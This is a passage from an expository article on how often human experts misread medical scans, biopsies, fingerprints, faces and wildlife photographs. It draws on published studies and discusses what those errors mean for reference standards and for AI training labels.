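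Hindsight also matters in court. Brady notes that knowing the outcome often influences expert witnesses, and that jurors can see an abnormality once somebody points it out. A Wisconsin appeals court accepted that a radiologist can follow every proper procedure and still miss something that looks obvious afterwards. That is a good reason not to call the radiologist negligent, but anyone who relies on the report still gets a wrong result.

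### When the reference standard may be wrong

The MERIDIAN study tested MRI on fetuses whose ultrasound scans had suggested a brain abnormality. *Analysis of errors made on in utero MR studies* (Batty, Gawne-Cain and colleagues, 2018) compared the MRI reports on 570 of these fetuses with autopsy results or scans taken up to six months after birth. The MRI diagnosis was wrong in 40 cases (7.0%), while ultrasound had been wrong in 183.

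One radiologist at the central site, who had reported more than 1,000 of these scans before the study began, got 12 of 316 wrong (3.8%). The less experienced radiologists at the other centres got 28 of 254 wrong (11.0%). Experience probably explains much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it, because the scans were not assigned at random. Reviewers also blamed six of the other centres' errors, but none of the central reader's, on poor images that the radiologist should have had retaken.

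Two specialists then reread the 40 scans with the same information as the original radiologists and without knowing the outcome. In 14 cases they agreed with the reference diagnosis. In 8 cases their diagnosis differed from both the original report and the reference, which also differed from each other. In the remaining 18 they agreed with the original report, which MERIDIAN had counted as wrong. They changed their minds about only one of these 18 after learning the outcome.

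Either the abnormality was too subtle for any radiologist to see on the scan, or the reference was wrong. Batty and colleagues give some reason to suspect the reference. It often came from an ultrasound scan after birth, which shows the back of the brain poorly, and half of the 18 disputed cases concerned that region.

Ten of the central reader's 12 errors were among the 18. If the reference was wrong in all ten, this reader's error rate was 0.6% rather than 3.8%. But the specialists reread only the scans that MERIDIAN had counted as errors, so their review could lower the error rate but not raise it.

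### Do the errors matter?

Many misreadings harm no one, because they are trivial or another doctor corrects them in time. Shore noted in 2007 that nobody seemed to have established how missed findings relate to patient harm. The share of misreadings that matter also varies widely between types of scan. In MERIDIAN, a fetal medicine specialist judged that 22 of the 40 errors would probably have changed what doctors told the parents about the child's prospects, and that 7 of these would have affected discussions about ending the pregnancy. The radiologists had reported at least 70% certainty in 31 of the 40 errors.

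Siewert and colleagues (2008), cited in Brady's list, found that first and second readings conflicted in 31–37% of CT scans of cancer patients, and that the second reading led to a change of treatment in up to 23%. A changed treatment doesn't prove that the second reader was right.

An error rate that counts every mistake equally therefore overstates the danger to patients. It is still the relevant rate when the reading becomes a label for training software, because a mistake that a doctor would have caught later stays in the dataset.

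### Clear and borderline biopsies

When a radiologist suspects cancer, a pathologist usually checks by examining a biopsy under a microscope. The pathologist's diagnosis then serves as the reference standard. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, tested how reliable that diagnosis is. They recruited 115 pathologists from eight US states and gave each one 60 breast biopsies from a collection of 240, with one slide per biopsy. Three leading specialists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for every slide. The pathologists matched the reference diagnosis in 75% of 6,900 readings.

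In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test on skin biopsies, with 187 pathologists from ten states and another 240 cases. The idea came from Elmore's own skin biopsy, which had received three different diagnoses, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma (a cancer of the pigment cells that has begun to spread deeper into the skin). The study sorted diagnoses into five classes by the treatment they require.

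| Tissue | Panel's diagnosis | Readings that matched it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast | Benign, no abnormal-looking cells | 87% |
| Breast | Atypia (abnormal-looking cells that raise the risk of cancer) | 48% |
| Breast | Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% |
| Breast | Invasive cancer | 96% |
| Skin | Class I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 92% |
| Skin | Class II: moderately abnormal mole | 25% |
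| Skin | Class III: severely abnormal mole, or melanoma still in the top layer | 40% |
| Skin | Class IV: early invasive melanoma | 43% |
| Skin | Class V: more advanced invasive melanoma | 72% |

Pathologists did best at the two ends of each scale. They rarely confused invasive breast cancer with benign tissue, calling invasive cancer benign in 3 of 663 readings and benign tissue invasive cancer in 21 of 2,070. In the middle of the scale, pathologists often disagreed with their own earlier readings. When 118 pathologists reread the same skin slides at least eight months later, they chose the same class 67% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time for slides they had first put in class II.

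Some of these disagreements may not be errors. They still matter, because each patient is treated according to a single diagnosis. Tissue varies continuously from normal to cancerous, and pathologists have to divide that range into categories. The three breast specialists agreed unanimously on only 75% of cases before discussing them. According to the breast study, there is no evidence that their classifications predict patients' outcomes better than those of the pathologists they were judging.

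### From the test to the clinic

Both tests contained far more borderline cases than a pathologist normally sees. Only 10% of the skin biopsies were in class I, compared with 83% in practice. Across all the skin biopsies, 52% of readings matched the panel. Elmore and colleagues then reweighted the classes to match the mix in a large US health plan and estimated that a panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses. Both calculations use the same accuracy within each class, so the entire rise comes from the larger share of easy cases.

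A worrying result is less likely to be confirmed than the average diagnosis. The panel would confirm an estimated 92% of class I diagnoses, but only 26% in class II, 35% in class III and 51% in class IV. It would move about 16% of the patients diagnosed with invasive melanoma down to class I or II, but only about 0.5% of the patients diagnosed in those two classes up to invasive melanoma. The reason is low prevalence, as in the example of the rare wild cat.

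Pathologists in these tests also couldn't order extra stains, look at further slides or ask a colleague, as they usually can. In the breast study, they said they would have wanted a second opinion on 36% of their readings, and they disagreed with the panel on 37% of those. They also disagreed with the panel on 18% of the readings for which they wanted no second opinion, so asking for help only when in doubt would have left many disagreements unresolved.

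Experience does not eliminate misreadings. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. *Pathologist characteristics associated with accuracy and reproducibility of melanocytic skin lesion interpretation* (2018) likewise found that pathologists with specialty training and more experience of these lesions made more accurate diagnoses.

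The German study *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies et al., 2025) avoids some of the artificiality of hand-picked cases by using cases as they arrived. It collected 792 lesions that doctors at eight university hospitals had suspected of being melanoma. Eight pathologists, with a median of 34 years' experience, independently examined digital images of the slides. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 melanomas still confined to the top layer of skin.

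The panel's diagnosis differed from the hospital pathologist's in 14.9% of cases. Some of these differences may not be hospital errors, because the hospital pathologists sometimes had additional stains or findings from other examinations. The strongest evidence of hospital error is the 11 cases (1.4%) in which all eight experts independently agreed on a diagnosis different from the hospital's.

The panel also disagreed with the dermatologists, who had examined the lesions in person, in about a third of cases. Most of these disagreements were over suspected melanomas that the panel ruled out. Ordering a biopsy to be safe is not a mistake, so the disagreements reflect the difficulty of judging a mole by eye more than carelessness.

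Haggenmüller and colleagues released the images and the panel's diagnoses for other researchers, including AI developers, to use. For 72 lesions, fewer than five of the eight experts agreed on a diagnosis, so the most experienced expert decided. This pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the other seven. Of the 199 lesions labeled invasive melanoma in the dataset, 37 have that label because of this pathologist's decision.

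## How often do examiners misjudge fingerprints and faces that a computer has found?

Whether two fingerprints came from the same finger or two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, unlike a borderline biopsy, which pathologists can argue about indefinitely. Researchers can therefore measure examiners' errors directly by testing them on images of known origin.

Fingerprint and face searches follow similar steps. Police or passport staff submit an image, and software searches a large database and returns a candidate list of the most similar images. A person then decides whether any candidate matches. In fingerprint searches, the submitted image is usually a latent print, which is a mark left by accident at a crime scene and is often small or smudged. The candidates are clearer prints that police or other agencies took from known people.

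The search makes the examiner's job harder in one respect, because the software picks candidates that resemble the print or face being searched. It can return a list of look-alikes even when the right person isn't in the database. Larger databases contain closer look-alikes, and better software finds them more reliably.

### Fingerprint examiners

Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues report the FBI's most recent test of this kind in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025). For the test, 156 practising US examiners compared latent prints with candidates from searches of the FBI's database. The researchers assigned each examiner 20 matching pairs and 80 non-matching pairs, without revealing the proportions. Of the 14,224 responses, 2,830 were on matching pairs and 11,394 on non-matching pairs (To and Cuellar, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner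 Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, 2026).

| Examiner's answer | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification (same finger) | 62.6% | 0.2% (wrong) |
| Exclusion (different fingers) | 4.2% (wrong) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value (latent print too poor to compare) | 15.8% | 17.2% |

False identifications were very rare, at roughly 23 in 11,394 responses, and one examiner made more than half of them. That examiner must have wrongly matched more than one in ten of the non-matching pairs they saw, while the other 155 together had a rate of about 0.1% at most, so the average of 0.2% is a poor estimate for either. A court would want to know which kind of examiner was testifying, but it can't find out from this study because the FBI promised participants anonymity. In its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* (2022),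 the FBI said it would destroy the records that linked names to answers.

No two examiners made the same false identification, although about 75 examiners on average judged each non-matching pair. But other examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions. If examiners made these mistakes independently, a second examiner would repeat only about 4%, the ordinary rate of wrong exclusions. Some pairs evidently mislead many examiners, for example because the finger twisted as it touched the surface.

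Another published false positive rate for this study is 0.29%, which is consistent with the 0.2%. The 0.2% is a share of all responses to non-matching pairs, including "inconclusive" and "no value". Only 70% of the responses were definite answers, and 0.2% divided by 70% is 0.29%. Because the 0.2% is rounded, excluding only the "no value" responses could also give 0.29%.

### Has anything changed since 2011?

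The 2025 study repeated an earlier one that the FBI had commissioned after it matched a print from the 2004 Madrid bombing to the wrong man. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744 pairs. The examiners made 6 false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs (0.1%) and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs they compared. Most examiners (85%) made at least one wrong exclusion, yet 65% said they weren't aware of having made one since their training.

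The 7.5% is not directly comparable with the 4.2% from 2025, because it leaves out prints that the examiner judged to have no value. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, also recalculated the 2011 rates without the inconclusive answers. Using the same denominators for both studies gives this comparison:

| Error rate | Ulery and colleagues (2011) | Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) |
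| --- | --- | --- |
| False identifications, all responses | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| False identifications, definite answers only | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Wrong exclusions, all responses | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Wrong exclusions, definite answers only | 14.2% | 6.3% |

In a 2011 study by Ulery and colleagues, examiners who gave a definite answer about a matching pair of fingerprints were wrong about one time in seven. In a 2025 study, the rate was about one in sixteen. Examiners may have improved, but the two studies used different prints, and Ulery and colleagues deliberately included poor-quality ones.

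The FBI had feared that false identifications would increase. According to the study instructions in Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022), the first study used a database of 580 million fingers and the second used one of 1.28 billion. The newer search software was also better at finding look-alikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues found no evidence of an increase and suggest that agencies' precautions may be working. The small difference between the two studies' false identification rates, 0.1% and 0.2%, is no reason to doubt their finding, since one examiner could account for all of it.

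But 0.2% is an average over easy and hard pairs, and it can be far too low for the hardest. Koehler and Liu studied a compulsory proficiency test that 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies took. It included two "close non-matches", pairs of prints from different people with many features in common. Their abstract, reproduced in Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020), reports false positives in 17 of 107 answers for one pair (15.9%) and 27 of 96 for the other (28.1%). Two pairs are too few to establish a general error rate, but the results show that many agencies can make the same false identification, so a second examiner may not catch it. This never happened in either FBI study.

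The share of identifications that are wrong also depends on how many candidates are true matches. In the 2025 study, where a fifth of the pairs matched, about 1% of identifications were wrong. Suppose each search returns 20 candidates and the right finger is on the list in half of the searches, so one comparison in 40 is a match. Of 10,000 comparisons, 250 would be matches, and examiners would identify about 157 of them. They would also wrongly identify about 20 of the other 9,750, so 11% of their identifications would be wrong. The 11% is probably too high, because most candidates on a real list look less like the latent print than the ones the researchers chose.

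### How examiners differ, and what a second one catches

Examiners differ at least as much in how often they reach a definite conclusion as in how often they are wrong. Ulery and colleagues found that individual examiners reached one on between 7% and 96% of non-matching pairs and between 15% and 64% of matching pairs. Each examiner saw only about 33 non-matching and 69 matching pairs, so chance exaggerates the spread, but much of it is probably real. One examiner wrongly excluded no pairs but correctly excluded only 5% of the non-matching pairs they compared. Another excluded all of the non-matching pairs but also wrongly excluded 34% of the matching ones. Certified examiners reached more conclusions without being significantly more or less accurate, and years of experience made no significant difference.

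Hicklin and colleagues (2020) attributed disagreements partly to the images and partly to how much detail each examiner requires to reach a conclusion. Luby and Kadane suggest separating these causes by checking whether the inconclusive decisions come from everyone judging the same few image pairs inconclusive, or from a few examiners judging every pair inconclusive. In the 2011 data, all the examiners who saw a given pair often agreed on whether it allowed a conclusion, which suggests that the images are a major cause.

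Examiners also usually reach the same decision when they see the same prints again. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the original examiners on 25 pairs each had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions, and most changes were to "inconclusive". They repeated none of their false identifications but 30% of their wrong exclusions. This suggests that misleading images cause wrong exclusions more often than false identifications, which look more like lapses.

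A second opinion is particularly good at catching false identifications. In the *Miami Dade Research Study*, 109 examiners working alone had a false positive rate of 3.0% and a false negative rate of 7.5%. For decisions that a second examiner had checked, the rates were 0.0% and 2.9%. The 0.0% comes from a small sample, since only 532 decisions were checked, compared with 4,536 that were not.

The US guidelines in force at the time of the 2011 study required a second examiner to verify identifications but not exclusions. This protected innocent people against false identifications, the rarer mistake, but left wrong exclusions mostly unchecked. A guilty person whom an examiner wrongly excludes may drop out of the investigation.

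### Passport officers

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 30 passport officers in Sydney, who compare faces all day. Students walked up to the officers' desks, and the officer's screen showed a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking one. The officers had ten seconds to decide whether it matched. They accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones.

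Real impostors might escape detection more often than those in the study. The study's photographs were a few days old, whereas a passport photograph may be years old. The researchers also chose each false photograph from just 17 students of the same sex, while somebody buying a stolen passport can look for a closer resemblance.

Two years later, White and colleagues compared 27 officers with 38 untrained students on pairs of photographs. Together, the two groups correctly judged 71% of the matching pairs and 89% of the non-matching ones. The officers took much longer than the students but had no significant overall advantage. On a standard face-matching test, 30 officers averaged 79%, against 81% for the general population. Officers with more years of service did no better on any of the tests, although some individuals scored 100%.

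These tests involved one comparison at a time. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people review the candidates that a database search returns. Australia's passport office searches its records for each applicant's face to catch people applying under a second name. The researchers ran such searches on more than a million passport photographs and showed participants the applicant's photograph with eight candidates. On half of the lists, they replaced the weakest match with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

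In the first experiment, 36 students had unlimited time. They were right on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. In the second, everyone had 18 seconds per list:

| Group | Participants | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review candidate lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

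Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the professional officers did. The officers still did much better than chance, since picking at random among the nine possible answers would be right only 11% of the time. But when the applicant was absent, participants very often chose an innocent look-alike.

The officers had worked at the passport office for an average of eight years and checked about 60 lists a day. Length of service again made no difference to their scores. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, a much wider gap than the one between the groups.

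The officers' accuracy at work could be quite different from 48%. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, so nearly all real lists contain only strangers. An officer who picked somebody from half of those lists would raise about 200 false alarms for every fraud. Officers presumably become more reluctant to pick anyone, which reduces false alarms but makes them miss more fraud. Laboratory studies have found that people miss a larger share of mismatched photographs when mismatches are rare.

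### Forensic facial examiners

The seven specialists in that experiment did about 20 percentage points better than everyone else under the same time limit. They missed applicants about as often as the other groups but chose the wrong face much less often. White and colleagues couldn't tell whether training explained this or whether people with a talent for faces had stayed in the job.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which 57 forensic facial examiners from five continents compared 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The examiners had three months and could use their usual tools. The study also tested facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons for police, and "superrecognizers", people with an unusual talent for faces. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong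 support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

The researchers scored these ratings by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the participant gave a randomly chosen same-person pair a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guesser scores 0.5.

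| Group | Participants | Median AUC | Better than 95% of students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Superrecognizers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | |

Individual accuracy varied widely around the medians. Each of the three specialist groups included at least one person who did worse than the median student, and every group except the students included someone with a perfect score. A facial examiner is therefore likely, but not certain, to be accurate. The three specialist groups also did not differ reliably in the statistical tests.

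The examiners rarely made confident mistakes. They gave the highest "same person" rating in 0.9% of their judgments of different-person pairs, or about 4 out of 456, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.2%. The test included only eight such pairs.

When Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of four examiners or three superrecognizers, the median AUC rose to 1.0. Averaging ten students' ratings gave only 0.88, below the median for a single examiner. Like a majority vote, though, averaging can't remove a mistake that most of the judges share, and 20 pairs are too few to show that a group never errs.

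Phillips and colleagues tested four face recognition algorithms on the same pairs. One from 2015 scored 0.68, the same as the median student, and one from 2016 scored 0.76, the same as the fingerprint examiners. The two from 2017 scored 0.85 and 0.96. The best algorithm beat the median face examiner, but 35% of the face examiners beat it. Averaging one face examiner's ratings with that algorithm's gave a median score of 1.0, higher than averaging two examiners' ratings. Adding the 2015 algorithm's ratings did not improve an examiner's score, so working differently from a person is not enough to make a weak algorithm a useful second opinion.

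In a later study, *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification*, Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by using pairs in which one person wore a mask over half the face. They chose the 20 pairs that people in a pilot study had found hardest.

| Group | Correct | Wrong | No decision | Wrong, as a share of definite answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
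| 61 facial examiners | 74.8% | 16.4% | 8.8% | 18% |
| 39 professional teams | 79.6% | 9.2% | 11.2% | 10% |
| 84 untrained people | 57.5% | 39.1% | 3.4% | 40% |

The teams made fewer errors than individual examiners, partly because they declined to decide slightly more often. The last column shows that they were also wrong less often when they did decide, although their share of correct answers wasn't significantly higher. Even so, one in ten definite answers from professional teams was wrong, as was one in six from examiners working alone. The score counts any rating on the wrong side of zero as an error, however confident the examiner was.

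### Where the software stands now

The algorithms that Phillips and colleagues tested are now at least nine years old. Noyes and colleagues also ran six face recognition algorithms on their masked pairs and report high accuracy on images that untrained people could barely judge. We can no longer safely assume that the person reviewing the results of a face search compares two faces better than the software does.

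Fingerprint searches are also very accurate. ID Tech Wire (2026) reported that the leading entry in an evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, ranked the right finger first in 99.3% of searches. This figure isn't comparable to the 62.6% of matching pairs that human examiners identified, because the software only had to rank the right finger above the others, while the examiners had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to name somebody. On another set of prints, with a threshold that limited false positives to 1%, the software missed 4.85% of the matches.

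Better ranking doesn't remove the danger when the right person isn't in the database, because the top candidate is then always the wrong person. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reports experiments in which participants acted as eyewitnesses. When a photo lineup included such a candidate, they picked the wrong person more often and felt more confident about it. Police normally have a trained examiner choose from the candidate list first, but the examiner chooses from the same look-alikes.

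### Two jobs that look alike

Fingerprint examiners and passport officers both judge whether the candidates a computer finds are matches. Fingerprint examiners wrongly matched 0.2% of non-matching pairs, while passport officers did no better than students. But the tests differed in ways that favoured the fingerprint examiners. The examiners could decline to reach a conclusion, and did so on 30% of non-matching pairs, whereas passport officers had to answer within 18 seconds. The adult photographs were also taken nearly ten years apart on average, so the faces had aged.

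The trade-off for the examiners' low rate of false identifications is that they identified fewer than two thirds of the matching pairs. Ulery and colleagues note that the profession considers a false identification a worse mistake than a wrong exclusion. Passport officers might well make fewer false matches too if they were allowed to answer "not sure".

Two comparisons come closer to isolating skill. The specialist facial examiners did far better than the passport officers when both groups saw the same kind of candidate lists for 18 seconds. In a study by Phillips and colleagues, fingerprint examiners had three months to compare faces but did only somewhat better than students who finished in a single session. Their expertise in comparing prints didn't make them experts at comparing images in general.

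White and colleagues recommend choosing staff for such jobs by testing them on images with known answers, because differences between individuals are large and stable.

### Does a test show what happens in real cases?

Most of the fingerprint examiners in these studies were volunteers, and all knew they were being tested. Examiners who expect to do badly may not volunteer, and those who know that every pair has a correct answer may take more care than they would on a busy day at work. Both effects would make the measured error rate too low.

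Other differences could make examiners err more often in tests than in real cases. A mistake in an anonymous test sends nobody to prison, so examiners may be less careful. The FBI expected participants in the 2022 test to spend 8 to 12 hours on it, or about 5 to 7 minutes per pair. Participants also worked alone, without the colleagues and second checks that a laboratory provides. Nobody knows whether, or how far, these opposing effects cancel out.

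When errors are this rare, the choice of participants can change the error rate considerably. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) re-examines a palm print study in which 18% of the 226 participants worked outside the United States. That 18% made half of the false positive errors, so a study limited to participants working in the United States would have reported a much lower rate.

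Missing answers can also make examiners look more accurate than they are, if they skip the hard pairs. In the 2025 fingerprint study, about 9% of the assigned comparisons had no response. To and Cuellar note that participants couldn't skip or reorder pairs, so they couldn't choose only the easy ones. Those who gave up early may still have differed from those who finished.

The Chinese test was compulsory, so it avoided the problem of relying on volunteers. Its false positive rates were far higher, but its pairs were also much harder. The passport officers took their tests at their workplace during normal hours, and their results were similarly discouraging. Both groups knew they were being tested.

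Records of real casework avoid that problem and can show how much examiners differ, but not how often they are wrong, because nobody knows for certain who left the prints. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, studied such records for 20,494 latent prints that 17 certified examiners in Houston handled in 2018. Measuring how often examiners are wrong in casework requires mixing prints of known origin into their ordinary workload without telling them, which CSAFE has also planned to do. Ulery and colleagues considered doing this for their own study but decided against it, partly because many laboratories still work with physical evidence that is hard to fake.

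## How often do biologists misidentify animals in photographs?

Biologists compare photographs of animals much as fingerprint examiners compare prints, but researchers have tested the biologists far less. In *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*, Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2015) describe 225 cameras in a Tanzanian national park that took 1.2 million sets of pictures in three years. McKibben and Frey (2021) complain in *Linking camera-trap data to taxonomy* that most camera-trap studies treat expert identification as the gold standard and that few report error rates.

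Biologists may have to identify the species in a photograph or, when estimating the size of a population, tell individuals apart by their spots, stripes or scales. *AI and population monitoring; does it really make a difference?* (Jordan, 2025) describes software for recognising individuals that returns a list of possible matches, as a fingerprint search does.

### Sixteen snow leopards

In the wild, nobody knows for certain which snow leopard walked past a camera. For *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation* (2020), Johansson, Samelius and colleagues therefore put camera traps in seven European zoos and let only one leopard at a time into each enclosure. They assembled 40 "capture events", each a series of 3 to 11 photographs of one of 16 leopards, and blurred the backgrounds so that nobody could recognise an enclosure. Eight observers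 then sorted the events by individual. Four of them were experts who had done this in earlier research, and three of those had published population estimates based on camera-trap photographs.

The observers misclassified 12.5% of events overall. The experts' rate was 9.9% and the others' was 14.6%.

Observers could set aside an event as too difficult, although the researchers had chosen only events with enough detail to identify the animal. Counting these refusals as errors raises the experts' error rate to 15.1%. Being able to set events aside didn't seem to prevent mistakes. Half of the observers set aside two events in which the other half had no trouble identifying the animal. Seven of the eight observers misidentified the animal in another event, so a vote among them would probably not have corrected the error.

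Most of the mistakes were splitting errors, in which an observer fails to recognise a leopard and records it as a new animal, creating a "ghost" that doesn't exist. In a combining error, the observer treats two leopards as one, so a real animal is lost from the count. An observer can also make both errors at once by moving a picture from one leopard's record to another's, which leaves the number of animals unchanged. When these double mistakes are counted as both types, splitting errors affected 11.1% of events and combining errors 3.7%. The experts created an average of 2.5 ghosts each.

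Fingerprint examiners show the same imbalance between missed and false matches, but a biologist who misses a match counts the same animal twice, which inflates the estimated size of an endangered population.

### How one missed match adds five animals

Researchers can't photograph every animal, so they estimate the population size from how often they see the same ones again. Suppose a first survey photographs 10 leopards and a second survey also photographs 10, including 5 from the first. Half of the leopards in the second survey had been photographed before, which suggests that the first survey caught half of the population, so the estimate is 20. In general, the estimate is the number seen in the first survey times the number seen in the second, divided by the number seen in both (here, 10 × 10 / 5).

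Now suppose the biologist fails to recognise one of the five familiar leopards. In the table, 1 means a survey photographed the animal and 0 means it did not.

| First survey | Second survey | Animals, sorted correctly | Animals, after one splitting error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Different animals seen | | 15 | 16 |
| Estimated population | | 20 | 25 |

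One mistake in 20 identifications added one nonexistent leopard to the list but raised the population estimate by five. The mistake made the list longer, and it also made leopards look harder to photograph, because one animal seen twice was recorded as two animals seen once. The calculation therefore overestimated how many leopards the cameras had missed.

Each further splitting error would raise the estimate by more than the last. A second would raise it to about 33 and a third to 50. A combining error would lower the estimate only slightly, from 20 to about 17, so the two kinds of error wouldn't cancel out even if they were equally common.

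Real surveys usually have more than two rounds, which reduces the effect. In simulations by Johansson and colleagues with 16 leopards and 7 to 30 rounds, a single splitting error added between one and eight animals to the estimate.

The zoo experiment had five rounds. The observers' population estimates averaged 35% above the true number of 16 leopards, and the experts' averaged 33% above it. Perfect sorting would have given an estimate of 16.6, so misidentification caused nearly all of the excess. One expert estimated 16.1 leopards, while the other three were between 42% and 47% too high.

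Four experts are too few to show how biologists perform in general. Field researchers, unlike the zoo observers, know the place and date of each picture, but they also work with pictures that nobody selected for being identifiable. Errors could still have serious consequences. Johansson and colleagues note that the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the snow leopard from "Endangered" to "Vulnerable" largely on the basis of camera-trap studies. If the population estimates behind that decision were a third too high, the real population would be a quarter smaller than reported.

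Statisticians can partly compensate for ghosts. In *Ghostbusting*, Kodi, Howard and colleagues (2024) simulated surveys and added ghosts equal to 30% of the number of animals detected. A standard method then overestimated the population by 43% to 71%. Their alternative ignores every animal seen only once, because most ghosts appear only once. This reduces the bias but also discards sightings of real animals, which makes the estimate less precise.

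### A database with too many salamanders

Ghosts also occur outside experiments. Each fire salamander has a unique pattern of yellow spots, and field researchers in northern Israel had sorted 2,440 photographs into 1,431 individuals by comparing each new picture with a library of earlier ones. These researchers worked with the animals, unlike the people who labeled ImageNet's wildlife photographs.

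In *Accurate automated photo-identification of Near Eastern and European fire salamanders*, Yesharim, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used these labels to test matching software they were developing. The software ranked the labelled individual first for 81.7% of photographs and in the top two for 91.3%. The researchers suspected that the labelled individual often came second because the same salamander had two labels, which would make the software's first answer right too.

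Expert ecologists confirmed that 31 of 51 such pairs of labels belonged to the same animal. The researchers then had the software find the three closest matches for every individual in the database. Another person screened these matches first, and the experts then confirmed 316 more merges of labels. The audit ended with 1,094 salamanders, so the original count was 31% too high.

Nearly all the corrections concerned one nature reserve, Tel Dan, where the audit reduced the count of individuals from a single season from 832 to 553. At the Haifa sites, which together had just over 200 salamanders, the audit changed one label. A larger photo library gives a person more chances to overlook a match, but different teams surveyed the two areas, so size may not fully explain the difference.

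The experts rejected 20 of the first 51 pairs the software proposed. The software also flagged 61 labels as possibly mixing different animals, and the experts agreed about only three. But any ghost that both the original researcher and the software missed is still in the database.

Jordan and her team estimated the population of the Kapitia skink, a critically endangered lizard in New Zealand, once from photographs matched by eye and once from photographs matched with software. In one case, using the software prevented an overestimate of more than 10%. Yesharim and colleagues report that experienced observers in that study had recorded 42 previously seen skinks as new but had never mistaken two different skinks for the same one.

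### Giraffes and gazelles

Naming a species is much easier when no other species looks like it. In the Serengeti project, more than 28,000 registered volunteers named the animals online, and the species with the most votes became the label. Swanson and colleagues compared these labels with experts' answers for 4,149 sets of pictures and found that 96.6% matched. The volunteers recognised all 92 giraffes and 885 of 888 zebras, but only 55 of 67 Grant's gazelles. They mistook 11 of the other 12 for the much more common Thomson's gazelle.

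A later analysis, *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016), found that rare species generally had higher rates of both false positives and false negatives. Labels are therefore likely to be less reliable for the rare species that biologists particularly want to find.

The experts' answers were the reference standard in this project, so the 96.6% does not measure their accuracy. On the 135 pictures that more than one expert examined, they agreed on the number of animals only 74% of the time. If untrained volunteers can recognise a giraffe, biologists probably make most of their mistakes on species that resemble each other.

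### Bobcat or lynx?

Bobcats and Canada lynx are similar wild cats whose ranges overlap in southern Canada and the northern United States. Telling them apart matters for conservation because US law protects the lynx as threatened across most of the country, while hunters may legally kill bobcats. Gooliaff and Hodges (2018), in *Measuring agreement among experts in classifying camera images of similar species*, asked 27 wildlife biologists to label pictures of these cats "bobcat", "lynx" or "unknown". The study used only pictures in which the animal was in focus and not too far away.

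On the 259 images shown without a location, the experts' chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.64. They all agreed on only 24% of the images. For 39%, at least one expert said "bobcat" and another said "lynx". Summer pictures were much harder than winter ones, probably because a lynx's summer coat is browner and more like a bobcat's. When the experts saw 40 of the pictures again ten weeks later, they changed an average of seven answers, and one expert changed 15.

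The 39% sounds worse than it is, because one dissenter among 27 experts is enough to prevent a unanimous answer. If each expert were wrong 4% of the time and the mistakes were random, more than 60% of images would receive at least one wrong answer.

The public had sent in the photographs, so nobody knew for certain which species of cat each one showed. If the majority was right every time, about 4% of the definite answers were wrong. Gooliaff and Hodges give 37% as the rate if the majority was always wrong, but that can't be correct, because 96% of the definite answers agreed with the majority. A better check is the 102 photographs taken where only one of the two species is known to live, and about 4% of the definite answers for those were also wrong.

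The majority was not always right, however. Two of the pictures showed the same animal from slightly different angles, and most experts called it a lynx in one and a bobcat in the other.

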